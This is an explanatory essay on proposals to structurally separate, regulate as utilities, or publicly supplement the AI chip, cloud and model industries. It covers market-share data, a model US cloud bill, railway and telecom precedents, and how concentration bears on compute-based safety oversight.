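# Structural separation, utility rules and public options for the AI industry, and what they mean for AI safety oversight

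## The layers of the AI industry and the remedies proposed for them

Antimonopoly scholars and campaigners propose structural separation, utility rules and public options for the AI industry, in which a few companies design most of the chips, own most of the data centres and supply most of the widely used models. Structural separation would bar a company from owning businesses in more than one of these layers. Utility rules would require data centre owners to serve similar customers on equal terms, and public options would provide government-owned computing and models alongside the private ones. Supporters of these remedies are mostly concerned with prices, innovation and political power. The remedies also matter for AI safety, because many plans for supervising dangerous AI development depend on there being only a few companies to supervise.

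### From a chatbot down to the chip factory

An AI product depends on a chain of suppliers that the industry calls the AI stack. *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the stack into four layers and traces OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, down through them.

The application is the part a person sees. ChatGPT takes a typed question, passes it to a model and shows what comes back. The model (GPT-4, when Narechania and Sitaraman wrote) is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, which the developer has fitted to a mass of data through training. Training and running such a model takes far more computing hardware than most companies own, so OpenAI used Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, which rents out data-centre capacity over the network. The cloud layer supplies compute, or processing power, usually counted in chips,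 chip-hours or total operations. Azure's servers need specialised processors, which Nvidia designed and TSMC, a Taiwanese contract manufacturer, made.

The model layer has more parts than the other three. Narechania and Sitaraman divide it into the data, the models trained on the data, and the ways outsiders access the models. Some developers keep the model on their own machines and let customers send requests through an application programming interface (API). Others put the parameters on a public hub for anyone to download. A developer can cut off API customers, but not people who have already downloaded the parameters.

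Ramzanali (2025) uses the same four layers in *How to Regulate the Cloud*, a blueprint for US legislation from the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, and observes that each layer depends on those beneath it but keeps some independence. But a single company can operate in several layers. Google, for example, designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, runs the third-largest cloud, trains the Gemini models and distributes them through its own products. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025. Anthropic, which develops the competing Claude models, leases Google's chips and also runs on Amazon's. Ramzanali describes the parent companies of the big clouds as their cloud customers' suppliers, customers, competitors and investors all at once. Several models can also depend on the same cloud or chip supplier,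 as Marciniak (2026) points out in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, so a buyer who compares three chatbots may have less choice than it seems.

### Who holds each layer

The newest market shares come from private trackers, which each count something different. For chips, Epoch AI estimates the computing power that the major designers shipped, and Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* reports the figures. For clouds, Synergy Research Group adds up what businesses spend, and Haranas (2026) reports the results in *Cloud Market Share Q3*. Market share is harder to measure for models. Infobae's *ChatGPT y Gemini dominan como los asistentes de IA más usados* (2026) reports browser visits to AI assistants, while *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* (2026) reports a count that also includes mobile apps. Big Technology's guide to enterprise AI reports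 the share of businesses that pay each developer, based on accounts at Ramp, a US supplier of company cards and spending software.

| Layer | What the tracker counts | Period (2026) | Largest shares | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Computing power shipped | April–June | Nvidia 62.5%, Google 25.4%, Amazon 4.6%, AMD 4.1%, Huawei 3.2% | Hindustan Times |
| Clouds | Business spending on cloud infrastructure | July–September | Amazon 26%, Microsoft 19%, Google 16%, Oracle 4%, Alibaba 4% | Haranas |
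| Models | Browser visits to assistants | September | ChatGPT 56.4%, Gemini 25.0%, Claude 9.6% | Infobae |
| Models | Visits including mobile apps | July–September | ChatGPT 81.4%, Claude 6.8%, Gemini 5% | *ChatGPT покрыл 81,4% трафика ИИ-ассистентов* |
| Models | Businesses paying the developer (Ramp customers) | September | Anthropic 43.8%, OpenAI 40.6% | Big Technology |

Epoch AI compares different chips by converting them all into equivalents of the H100, an older Nvidia processor. It divides the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's number, then multiplies by the quantity of chips. One million of Google's seventh-generation TPUs, each rated about 2.3 times as fast as an H100, count as 2.3 million H100s. Rated speed is a rough guide to actual speed, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* puts 90% confidence intervals around its estimates that mostly span a factor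 of two, so the decimals in the chip row mean little. Nvidia's lead is still clear, because its share has been at least 58% in every quarter since the start of 2025.

Nvidia's dominance depends on how the market is defined. Google and Amazon build chips largely for their own data centres. Without their chips, Nvidia has about 90% of the remainder by the same estimates (62.5 out of 69.8), which matches a New York Times estimate of its share of the chips in big AI projects. But excluding the two companies is getting harder to justify, because both rent their chips to other businesses, and Google now sells TPUs to other data-centre operators, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). Nvidia's share may also fall. A JPMorgan report described in NDTV Profit's *Nvidia Faces A New Challenge* puts its share of future computing agreements with leading AI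 developers at 39%, compared with more than 80% in 2023–2025, though this is one bank's reading of contracts that can change before any chips are delivered. In China, Nvidia's lead is already narrow. It had 34% of the AI chips shipped there in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28%, according to data from the research firm IDC in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (2026). Outside China, a shift from Nvidia to its rivals would reduce the industry's concentration less than the shares suggest, because TSMC makes chips for both Nvidia and its rivals.

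In the cloud layer, the three hyperscalers (Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud) together hold 61% of the market. Ramzanali's blueprint says two-thirds, a figure that comes from a Synergy Research Group release of February 2024. The gap probably reflects a change in how Synergy counts rather than a large loss of share, since Synergy's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) puts the three at 61% in the third quarter of 2023, 62% a year later and 63% in 2025. Their share did fall over the past year, from 63% to 61%. Synergy attributes the erosion of established providers' shares to "neoclouds", young companies such as CoreWeave that specialise in renting out AI chips. SpaceX, which bought the AI developer xAI in 2026, has entered Synergy's table at 3%, and Anthropic, itself a large cloud customer, at 2%.

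These cloud shares are an imperfect guide to AI, because AI-specific services make up only about a third of the spending that Synergy counts. Chip ownership is a better measure of who could train a very large model. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Chip ownership can differ from cloud share because chips that a company keeps for its own use don't generate cloud revenue.

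The model rows differ so much that no single share for a "frontier model market" is worth quoting. ChatGPT has somewhat more than half of browser visits, and four-fifths of visits when apps are included, yet more of Ramp's business customers pay Anthropic than OpenAI. Neither count of visits includes use through APIs, which is how most other software reaches a model. Ramp's customers include many technology and fast-growing firms, a weakness that the German investor article *Anthropic Aktie* (2026) notes while reporting that Anthropic took 58.7% of recorded AI spending in one week of November and OpenAI 37.2%. The Ramp figures do indicate that customers at this layer can buy from two suppliers at once. Only 55.9% of the businesses paid for AI in September, so at least half of those that paid must have paid both Anthropic and OpenAI.

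The model layer also changes faster than the two layers beneath it. ChatGPT's share of browser visits fell fifteen points from 71.8% in the eleven months after October 2025, while Gemini's share nearly doubled and Claude's quadrupled.

### What the proposals would do

Structural separation restricts which businesses a company may own. It is usually compared to a law that keeps railways out of coal mining. A railway that also sells coal has a reason to charge rival mines more for freight or delay their wagons, and an inspector may never be able to prove why the wagons were delayed. Keeping the railway out of mining removes that reason. In the AI industry, separation could mean that a cloud provider may not own a model developer, or that a chip designer may not own a cloud provider.

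A neutrality duty regulates the terms on which a company serves its customers, without changing who owns the company. A telephone company, for example, must connect every caller and may not give its own subsidiary a clearer line than a competitor gets. A compute provider under this duty would have to offer similar customers, including its own affiliates, the same prices and the same priority in the queue. Narechania and Sitaraman also discuss two related tools: rate regulation, in which an authority limits prices, and interoperability rules, which make it easier for a customer to combine suppliers or leave one.

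A public option is a service that government owns or runs alongside private ones, such as a public library in a town that also has bookshops. It gives people an alternative under rules the government sets, without restricting private providers. The public option discussed most often for AI is public compute, which is computing capacity that is publicly owned or publicly funded and that researchers, agencies or firms can use under public rules. Governments could also build their own models.

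Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to observe, steer or restrict AI development. Governments take a similar approach to dangerous drugs when they regulate pharmacies, which is easier than watching every patient. Chips suit this approach because they are physical goods made by only a few companies. The United States already uses one form of compute governance by restricting exports of Nvidia's most powerful processors to China. A milder form is the know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires a provider to verify and record who its customers are, as banks must when they open an account.

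An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, run, modify and share without asking the developer, who cannot recall them once they are released. Open-weight release differs from the other four terms in that a developer can choose it without any new law, but it bears on all of them because it immediately widens access. Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that it can substitute for competition. Anyone who downloads a large model still needs a rack of scarce chips to run it, probably in somebody else's data centre.

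### Antitrust and utility regulation

Governments already have antitrust law, but Narechania and Sitaraman argue for utility regulation as well because the two act at different times. Antitrust enforcement mostly works after the fact (*ex post*), one company at a time, while utility regulation sets duties in advance (*ex ante*) for every company of a certain kind.

Suppose a cloud provider is short of chips and supplies its own model developer before a rival developer that rents from the same data centre. Under US antitrust law, an agency or the injured rival would typically have to persuade a court that its definition of the relevant market is right, that the provider has power in that market, and that this conduct harmed competition rather than just one competitor. The market definition alone can affect the outcome, because a company's share depends on it. Nvidia, for example, has five-eighths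 of one plausible chip market and nine-tenths of another, as shown above. The provider may also reply that it had a legitimate business reason. If the rival wins, the remedy binds only that provider. Even if the court orders it to sell off a business, other companies remain free to combine the same two layers.

A neutrality duty requires less proof than antitrust law. The legislature has already decided that a cloud provider may not favour its affiliate, so a rival or regulator only has to show that two similar customers were treated differently, without defining a market or measuring the harm. But the rule also prohibits favouritism that would have hurt no one, and its drafters must correctly predict which conduct will matter in ten years. The difference is slightly smaller in practice, because antitrust agencies also review mergers before they happen and can act on predicted harm.

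Narechania and Sitaraman think rules set in advance are likely to work better for AI, because waiting gives the companies time to entrench themselves in the economy and in politics. They reject the common objection that the technology changes too fast for standing rules, arguing that the basic organisation of the supply chain is stable even when the products change. Two more years of data support this argument for the lower layers, where the same three companies lead the cloud market with nearly the same combined share and Nvidia still ships most of the computing power. The support is much weaker for models, and standing rules are harder to write for chatbots than for data centres, because the order of the leading model companies depends on the measure and has shifted within a year.

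The two kinds of law are compatible. Narechania and Sitaraman use "antimonopoly" to describe a set of tools that includes antitrust and goes beyond it. Marciniak, who writes about fundamental rights in the European Union, likewise regards competition enforcement as necessary but insufficient.

### Concentration as a harm and as a means of control

Writers across this subject disagree about how to interpret the shares in the table. Antimonopoly writers see the concentration itself as the harm. Narechania and Sitaraman link it to high prices, copying of customers' products, fragile supply, unequal wealth and outsized political influence, and Marciniak describes private governance, in which a company's contract terms work like public rules that nobody voted on. Advocates of compute governance see the same concentration as a means of control. TSMC, Nvidia and a few cloud providers occupy chokepoints,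 stages with so few suppliers that whoever controls them controls what follows, so a government that wants to know who is training a dangerous model can begin by asking very few companies. Remedies that increased the number of suppliers would give governments more companies to ask, and oversight that relied on having few suppliers would give governments a reason to protect those suppliers from competition. The two camps still overlap. Ramzanali's blueprint, which includes sample legislative text, combines structural separation and neutrality with know-your-customer duties for cloud providers.

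Five positions follow:

- Separate the ownership of chips, clouds and models.
- Leave ownership as it is, and put utility-style duties on the companies that provide compute.
- Build public compute and public models next to the private ones.
- Use the concentration of compute to govern AI development.
- Leave the structure of the industry alone.

Some of them combine easily. Narechania and Sitaraman want separation, neutrality and public options in the same toolkit.

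## The case for separating chips, clouds and models

Supporters of structural separation compare a cloud provider that also develops AI models to a railway that also sells coal. They doubt that rules can prevent favouritism when a company has so many ways to favour itself that are hard to detect, even in whose faults its engineers fix first. They would rather bar the company from competing with its customers.

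There is some evidence of this favouritism in AI. Ramzanali cites a January 2025 report in which the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) found that large cloud providers gave better prices to their business partners, especially AI developers they had invested in. The FTC also found that one provider held back scarce chips from a startup to serve a large AI partner. Both findings fit the theory, though a provider short of chips might put its largest customer first even without a stake in it.

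### Six reasons for separation

Ramzanali takes his justifications from *The Separation of Platforms and Commerce* (2019), which Lina Khan wrote before she became FTC chair. Khan argued for separating dominant online marketplaces, search engines and app stores from the goods and services sold through them. She studied earlier US separations in railways, banking, television and telecommunications, and found six recurring reasons for them. Some are economic and others concern democracy, and some apply to AI more strongly than others.

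Of the reasons for structural separation, conflict of interest best fits the AI industry. In one of Khan's examples, a bank that owned a copper business could refuse loans to competing copper companies or offer better terms to borrowers who bought its copper. Lawmakers treated the incentive and ability to discriminate as enough of a threat, whether or not the company had acted on them. Similarly, the argument for separating clouds from models is that a cloud provider with its own models could use its control over access to chips to disadvantage rival developers.

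Separation is also meant to stop a company from using protected profits to enter new markets. When US telephone companies moved into data processing in the 1960s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) feared that they would overcharge for telephone lines, which rival data processors had to rent, and use the money to undercut those rivals. The large cloud companies also have profits to spend on AI. Amazon Web Services earned about 60% of Amazon's operating income in the year to March 2025, by Ramzanali's calculation. But the telephone companies were regulated monopolies with an almost guaranteed return, whereas each of the cloud companies has two large competitors and no such guarantee.

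Separation can also protect essential services from trouble elsewhere in the same company. Regulators kept banks out of commerce partly so that an accident such as an oil spill could not bring down a bank. Similarly, an independent cloud company would be insulated from its former parent's heavy losses on AI models. Separation would do much less about the cloud outages that Ramzanali describes, which have grounded flights and halted government services, because just as many customers would still depend on the same data centres.

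The fourth reason is diversity. In 1970 the FCC barred the three national television networks from syndicating their own programmes or taking a financial interest in independent ones, because it believed their control was limiting what Americans could watch. In AI, the nearest equivalent to the choice of programmes is the range of models a cloud provider offers its customers.

Lawmakers also wanted to prevent excessive concentration of power. Narechania and Sitaraman make this argument about AI, warning that a few companies could gain outsized influence over public information and politics. Separation would divide that influence among more companies, although an independent Amazon Web Services would still be one of the largest in the industry.

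The last reason is that separation is easier to administer than equal-treatment rules. A regulator can check who owns a business more easily than it can keep watching prices, queues and service quality inside a company that knows far more than the regulator does. Khan quotes the head of the US Justice Department's antitrust division, who admitted that his agency found promises of non-discrimination and internal information barriers difficult to monitor. She therefore doubts that anything short of full separation would work for digital platforms, including letting a company keep both businesses but run them through separate affiliates.

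### Where to draw the line

A separation law has to specify which of the three boundaries between the AI stack's four layers a company may not cross. Khan's general test is whether a dominant platform competes with the businesses that depend on it. Under this test, a company could still own businesses that don't rely on its platform, and companies without market power could combine any businesses.

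Narechania and Sitaraman find harmful concentration within and across the layers of the AI stack, and they list structural separation first among the tools they would borrow from the law of networks, platforms and utilities. They also defend separation on innovation grounds, arguing that the present market structure may discourage companies from building new products on top of the chips, clouds and models. On this view, even concerns about bias and privacy may stem partly from market structure.

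Two campaigning research groups, the AI Now Institute and the Open Markets Institute, focus on the cloud. Ramzanali lists reports from both among those that discuss or call for separation in the cloud market, but says few authors have specified what policymakers should do. His own blueprint includes a complete model bill.

The bill draws its line directly above the cloud layer. It puts infrastructure as a service (rented servers, storage and networks) and platform as a service (tools customers use to run their own applications on that equipment) on one side. On the other side are AI models, AI applications and software as a service (finished programs that people use over the internet, such as web email). Ramzanali considers it infeasible to separate infrastructure from platform services, citing the Open Markets Institute.

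The prohibition in the most detailed proposal for separation doesn't cover chips. Amazon and Google could keep designing processors for their clouds, and Nvidia could own a cloud provider, even though a chip designer with its own cloud has the same reason to favour that cloud when chips are scarce.

### Section 101 of the model bill

Starting 12 months after enactment, Section 101 would make it unlawful for a covered cloud provider to "own, control, or have a beneficial interest in" a business that the bill would separate from cloud services. The bill covers anyone who offers infrastructure or platform services and anyone who owns, controls or has a beneficial interest in such a provider, so it covers Amazon as well as its cloud division.

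A company controls another if it holds at least 25% of the shares, has a right to at least 25% of the profits, would receive at least 25% of the assets if the other company closed, or can appoint at least 25% of the directors. It also has control if it meets a broader test from US foreign investment rules, which is based on actual influence.

The test for a beneficial interest is much wider, because access to competitively sensitive information or "the ability to affect the person's strategic decisions" is enough. Alphabet's stake in Anthropic, which Ramzanali put at 14%, would fall below the 25% threshold but meet this test if it came with such information or influence. Read literally, the definition does not require a shareholding. A model developer that received confidential plans for a provider's next data centre could acquire a beneficial interest in the provider, become a covered provider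 itself and lose the right to develop models. A court would probably read the definition more narrowly, but large AI developers and their cloud suppliers routinely need to plan together.

The section also forbids directors, officers, employees, agents and contractors from working for a cloud company and its former parent at the same time. Ramzanali wants the ban to stop sensitive information from passing between the two companies.

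An exception allows a cloud provider to develop and use AI models solely to improve its own operations, as long as it doesn't offer them to customers. Amazon Web Services could train a model to predict server failures but could not sell it. The exception does not mention software as a service, although the main prohibition covers any line of business that "utilizes" such software. Taken literally, the prohibition would stop a cloud company from running its payroll on online accounting software. This looks like a drafting mistake that Congress could easily fix.

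The table applies the text to seven companies, using the holdings Ramzanali listed in September 2025 and the 2026 cloud market data given earlier.

| Company | What brings it under the bill | What it could not keep as well |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Amazon Web Services | Alexa, its Nova models, any beneficial interest in Anthropic |
| Microsoft | Azure | Copilot, Office 365, any beneficial interest in OpenAI |
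| Alphabet | Google Cloud | Gemini, Gmail, any beneficial interest in Anthropic |
| xAI | The cloud business of its owner, SpaceX | The Grok models |
| Nvidia | Its cloud service, and any beneficial interest in CoreWeave or Nebius | Its AI models and applications, but not its chips |
| OpenAI | Possibly its investments in CoreWeave and the Stargate data centres | Its models, unless it gave up those investments |
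| Meta | Nothing, if it uses its data centres only for itself | Nothing |

Each company could choose which side to sell. Ramzanali expects the parents to give up their clouds, and argues that shareholders might gain because investors often value a conglomerate at less than the sum of its parts. But the business commentators he cites were discussing voluntary break-ups. A company that must sell within a year has a weaker bargaining position, and three of the world's largest cloud businesses would be for sale at the same time. Each parent would more likely distribute shares in its cloud company to its own shareholders. The same people would then own both companies at first, and any large shareholder with influence over both would break the law.

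An independent cloud company would also lose part of its current business. Section 101 prohibits a covered provider from developing AI models or making them available, so it would rule out a service like Amazon's Bedrock, which offers customers models from several developers. Customers could still install open-weight models on rented servers, and developers could still rent servers and sell access to their models directly. But a business that now gets computing and a choice of models from one supplier would need at least two.

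OpenAI's position shows how hard it is to draw a clear line between cloud providers and model developers. Selling access to a model through an API probably isn't a platform service under the bill's definition, which requires customers to run their own applications on the provider's equipment. A developer that hosts its customers' AI agents comes much closer to meeting that definition. Synergy Research Group already counts Anthropic as a cloud provider, so a bill meant to protect independent developers could prohibit some of their products.

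The bill also departs from Khan's principles by applying to cloud providers of every size. Ramzanali sees no need for a size threshold, because small businesses have little presence in the cloud market and new entrants should meet the same standards. But a mistreated customer can leave a small provider fairly easily, so the conflict of interest does much less harm. The bill would also prevent a young cloud company from challenging Google by combining computing with its own model.

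### Data centres that developers build for themselves

The largest gap in the bill is its exemption for private clouds, meaning computing that a company owns and uses itself. Ramzanali defends the exemption as practical, because companies of all sizes run their own computers and most do so without distorting any market. He acknowledges that a developer that builds its own data centres, such as Meta, would remain vertically integrated.

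The exemption could cover a large part of frontier development. Epoch AI estimates that Google and Meta are among the five companies that own most of the world's AI compute. The estimate doesn't distinguish chips the owners use from chips they rent out, which is the distinction that matters under the bill, but it does show that some of the most capable developers have enough hardware to train models without a cloud supplier.

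The exemption would also affect how the hyperscalers complied. The bill doesn't specify which data centres must go with a divested cloud company. Alphabet could keep the ones that train and run Gemini, sell only those that serve outside customers, and remain integrated from its TPU chips up to its chatbot. Supporters of separation could reply that this would still remove the main conflict of interest, because Alphabet would no longer have rival developers as customers. That is a reasonable answer to the concern about favouritism, but not to the concern about concentrated power. Alphabet could also still fund its models from its search profits.

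Rival developers could also have less computing to rent. A developer that rented out its spare chips would become a covered provider, so it might leave them idle or use them for less valuable work instead. The exemption also matters for safety oversight, because a developer that uses only its own data centres has no outside supplier to check its identity under the know-your-customer duty in section 203.

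### What earlier separations did

The closest precedent is the law behind the usual railway analogy. By 1900 six companies owned 90% of the anthracite (hard coal) in the United States, and independent mines complained that the railways did not give them enough wagons. In 1906 Congress passed the Hepburn Act, whose commodities clause forbade railways from carrying goods they had produced or had an interest in. The clause exempted timber, as well as goods a railway needed for its own operations, much as section 101 exempts internal AI models.

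The railways soon found ways around the clause. In 1909 the Supreme Court decided that a railway could carry coal it had mined if it sold the coal before transporting it, and could carry the coal of a genuinely distinct company in which it owned shares. In a 1915 case, the railway's vice-president was also president of the coal company, and the two companies shared directors and an office building. The Court found that they were not dealing at arm's length, but it was not settled until the 1920s that any unity of control broke the law. Even then, some critics doubted that the clause had worked, since railways continued to dominate the coal trade. Khan reports that others blamed J.P. Morgan and other large banks, which had arranged to control several of the companies involved.

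Section 101 would close most of these loopholes from the start. Its 25% and beneficial-interest tests would cover shareholdings, its staffing ban would bar shared managers, and because it covers owners, it would also apply to a financier who controlled both sides. That is a good argument for its broad definitions, even though they produce odd results.

Of the separations Khan examines, the one between banking and commerce has lasted longest and is the only one still in force. The Bank Holding Company Act of 1956 gave companies that owned two or more banks two years to sell their other businesses, twice as long as section 101 allows. The Act exempted companies that owned a single bank, and by 1970 the six largest US banks had reorganised to use the exemption. Congress then removed it. The Federal Reserve loosened the separation again from the late 1990s, and large banks moved into commodities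 such as aluminium.

In telecommunications, the government went further and broke up AT&T's Bell System, which provided local and long-distance telephone service and made telephone equipment. The Justice Department sued in 1974, alleging that AT&T refused to connect competitors to its local networks and gave them inferior maintenance. It argued that a ban on discrimination would not be enough while AT&T still had the incentive to discriminate. Under a settlement that a court approved in 1982, AT&T gave up its local telephone companies, which had to offer competing long-distance carriers connections equal to AT&T's in type, quality and price. A judge supervised the arrangement for twelve years, until Congress replaced it in 1996.

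It is hard to tell from the AT&T settlement what separation achieves alone, because the company's competitors gained equal access at the same time. The two remedies usually come together. Three of the five cases Khan describes in detail combined separation with a duty of equal treatment. Ramzanali quotes a claim that antitrust actions against IBM, AT&T and Microsoft benefited innovation in computing. Only AT&T was split up, though, so the claim supports antitrust pressure in general more than separation.

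The costs of separation can be large enough to persuade the agency that designed it to drop it, as happened at the FCC. In 1971 the FCC allowed telephone companies to enter data processing only through subsidiaries with separate accounts, officers, staff and equipment. It had trouble classifying services that mixed communication with processing, so in 1980 it distinguished basic from enhanced services and limited the separation to the two largest companies, AT&T and GTE. By 1986 it had decided that the rules imposed "significant costs on the public in decreased efficiency and innovation", and it replaced them with duties of equal access. A federal appeals court twice rejected the change because the FCC had not adequately explained how the weaker safeguards would prevent discrimination, so the dispute did not settle whether separation was worth its costs.

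Higher prices are one possible drawback of separation, because two separate companies may each add a markup where an integrated company would add one. Suppose customers buy 100 − *p* units of an AI service at price *p*, and the computing for each unit costs 20. A monopolist that owns both the cloud and the model maximises its profit, (*p* − 20)(100 − *p*), by charging 60, and sells 40 units. Now suppose the cloud company and the model developer are separate monopolists, and the cloud company charges the developer *w* per unit. The developer's most profitable price is (100 + *w*)/2, so the cloud company maximises its own profit, (*w* − 20)(100 − *w*)/2, by charging 60. Customers then pay 80 and buy only 20 units.

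The effect shrinks if either company faces competition. Contracts that lower the price of additional units can also reduce it, although the neutrality rules in section 102 of the bill would ban volume discounts. Khan accepts that separation may raise prices and weaken a platform's incentive to invest. But she expects independent companies to innovate more once they no longer fear the platform, and cites research suggesting that outsiders are more likely to produce disruptive inventions. Her evidence that platforms deter new companies comes largely from investors' statements, so it is uncertain how much innovation would increase.

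Separations can also outlast their purpose. The FCC observed as early as 1978 that satellites were bringing new television networks into the market, yet its restrictions on the old networks survived until 1995, partly because the Hollywood studios that benefited from them lobbied to keep them. For this reason, Khan recommends reviewing separations every two or three years. The model bill has no such review, so Congress would have to pass another law to change the boundary between clouds and models.

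## The case for utility-style duties on compute providers

Unlike separation, a neutrality duty would let Amazon, Microsoft and Google keep both their clouds and their models. It can combine a duty to serve with a duty of equal treatment. The duty to serve stops a provider from turning away a customer who is ready to pay and follow the rules. The duty of equal treatment stops it from giving one customer a higher price, a longer wait or a slower service than another in the same position. With only the duty to serve, a provider could accept a rival's order and charge it triple, and with only the duty of equal treatment, it could refuse an entire category of customers.

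### From the railways to net neutrality

Ramzanali traces neutrality rules back at least to the Roman Empire. The main starting point in US federal law is the Interstate Commerce Act of 1887, which required railways to charge "reasonable and just" rates, publish them and stop discriminating among shippers. It also targeted railways that charged more for a short journey than for a longer one on the same line, usually because only the longer route had competitors.

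The short-journey rule applied only under "substantially similar circumstances and conditions". In 1897 the Supreme Court decided that competition at the far end of the line could make the circumstances different, so railways could defend the price gap by pointing to the competition that had caused it. Congress did not remove the phrase until 1910. Section 102 of the Vanderbilt model bill protects "similarly situated users", so a cloud provider could try a similar defence.

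The Communications Act of 1934 extended the railway model to telephone companies. It required them to provide service on reasonable request and prohibited unreasonable discrimination. The FCC later used the statute to impose net neutrality, which bars broadband providers from blocking lawful internet traffic, slowing it down or selling priority. The agency applied the statute to broadband in 2015, reversed itself in 2017 and applied it again in 2024. In January 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the latest rules. It read the law as treating broadband as an information service, which the FCC may not regulate like a telephone line.

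The court ruled on the FCC's authority, not on whether neutrality is good policy. But a court could also rule against an agency that stretched an old statute to cover data centres, which is a good reason to pass a new law, as Ramzanali prefers.

### Section 102 of the model bill

Section 102 is mostly about equal treatment. It would prohibit a cloud provider from discriminating among similar users in access, price or quality of service. Those users include the provider's own businesses, companies it has invested in and its partner companies.

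The section contains no separate duty to serve. A provider could refuse every cryptocurrency miner and still comply, as long as it published the policy on its website. According to Ramzanali's summary, the bill would protect only customers seeking "lawful and reasonable use", but those words are not in the legislative text. Their absence could matter to a provider that wants to refuse a customer on safety grounds.

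The section also bans several practices outright, even where the customers involved are not similar.

| Banned practice | How it works | The concern |
|---|---|---|
| Volume and committed-spend discounts | A customer promises to spend a certain amount and pays less per unit | Large customers get private prices and have less reason to use a second cloud |
| Cloud credits and free trials | A startup gets free computing for a time | The startup builds on one provider's tools and then finds it expensive to leave |
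| Exit (egress) fees | The provider charges for moving data out | Customers stay with a provider they would otherwise leave |
| Priority for affiliates | The provider's own developer gets scarce chips before others | Rival developers fall behind |
| Bundles with unrelated products | The provider sells cloud services together with, for example, advertising | Competitors without the other product cannot match the offer |
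| Business use of customers' private data | The provider studies what its customers do and copies their products | Customers help to create their own competitors |

Section 102 only requires providers to publish their prices and charge similar customers the same. It does not limit price levels, whereas the 1887 Act required rates to be reasonable as well as equal.

The bill also creates no specialist regulator like the commission that supervised the railways. The FTC, the Justice Department and state attorneys general would enforce it, and an injured customer could sue for three times its losses. Private lawsuits partly address Khan's worry that regulators can't see inside a company, because a developer that sued could demand the provider's allocation records, though it would first have to suspect that something was wrong.

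### Ten thousand chips and two developers

Suppose a cloud has 10,000 free chips. Its affiliated developer and an unaffiliated one each want 8,000 of them for a training run that needs 3.6 million chip-hours. If the provider serves its affiliate first, the affiliate finishes in about 19 days, while the other developer has 2,000 chips and needs 75 days. If each gets 5,000, both finish in 30 days. (This assumes that doubling the chips halves the time, which is only roughly true.)

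Section 102 would forbid the provider to put its affiliate first, but it would not require an equal split. The provider could divide the chips in proportion to the orders. An affiliate that expected this could order 12,000 chips instead of 8,000 and get 6,000 to its rival's 4,000. Serving orders as they arrive would favour whoever heard about the new chips first. Regulators would have to check where the chips are as well as how many each company gets, because 5,000 chips in one building can train a large model faster than 5,000 scattered across five sites.

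A high price charged to everyone is harder to prevent with an equal-treatment rule. If the provider doubled its price from $3 to $6 per chip-hour, the unaffiliated developer's bill would rise from $10.8 million to $21.6 million. The affiliate's bill would rise too, but its payments would stay within the group. If the rival gave up, the affiliate could have all 8,000 chips it wanted, and the provider would have treated both customers alike. The parent company would lose the rent its rival would have paid, so the tactic would make sense only if weakening the rival was worth more. That is plausible when chips are scarce and models are profitable. An equal-treatment rule therefore probably needs to be combined with a price limit or separation to protect rivals in a shortage.

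Developers already rent chips from their competitors. SpaceX, which owns xAI and its Grok models, agreed in 2026 to rent chips in its Colossus 2 data centre to Reflection, a startup that develops open-weight models. According to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026), Reflection will pay $150 million a month through 2029, or about $6.3 billion in total, but after the first three months either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice. Anthropic and Google have made similar agreements with SpaceX. Reflection's only protection today is its contract, which allows SpaceX to end the deal to free chips for Grok, and section 102 would make it difficult for SpaceX to do so.

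### Extending the duty to models

Section 102 applies to clouds, but some economists would place similar duties on the developers of the most capable models. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (Vipra and Korinek, 2023) argues that these developers tend towards natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can serve the whole market more cheaply than several can, because training a model costs a great deal and serving one more customer costs little. For example, a model that costs $1 billion to train and $5 per customer to run has an average cost of $105 per customer with 10 million customers, but $15 with 100 million. A smaller competitor with an equally good model would have to charge more or lose money.

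A company in this position could also extend its power into the products that others build on its model. Vipra and Korinek therefore suggest that regulators may need to treat the leading developers like public utilities, requiring reasonable prices, equal access, disclosure and minimum quality standards, including for safety. They would intervene less in the market for models behind the frontier, where they expect strong competition.

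The market for AI models has not yet produced a monopoly, and many businesses pay both OpenAI and Anthropic. Vipra and Korinek also allow for a market led by a few companies, which fits the facts better. But a customer who can switch between two good models needs less protection than one who can't find chips anywhere, so the argument for a duty is weaker for model developers than for cloud providers.

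### Windsurf and Cursor

Coding tools are the clearest test so far. OpenAI and Anthropic supply models to companies that make these tools, and also sell competing tools of their own.

In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of the Claude capacity it supplied directly to Windsurf, a coding tool that OpenAI was reportedly about to buy for $3 billion. Windsurf complained that it had received less than five days' notice. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd for Anthropic to sell Claude to OpenAI, and that the company was short of computing capacity and wanted to reserve it for lasting customers. OpenAI's purchase fell through in July. Google hired Windsurf's chief executive and some of its researchers, the AI company Cognition bought the rest of the business, and Windsurf regained access to Claude.

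Cursor, a competing tool, had much more warning. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026, as International Business Times' *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models* reports. Two weeks later OpenAI gave notice that it would stop supplying Cursor, proposed 12 November as the shut-off date, and said it would provide no new models before then. OpenAI explained in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* that its contract let it cancel for a limited time after a change of ownership, and that it was giving the longest notice the contract provided.

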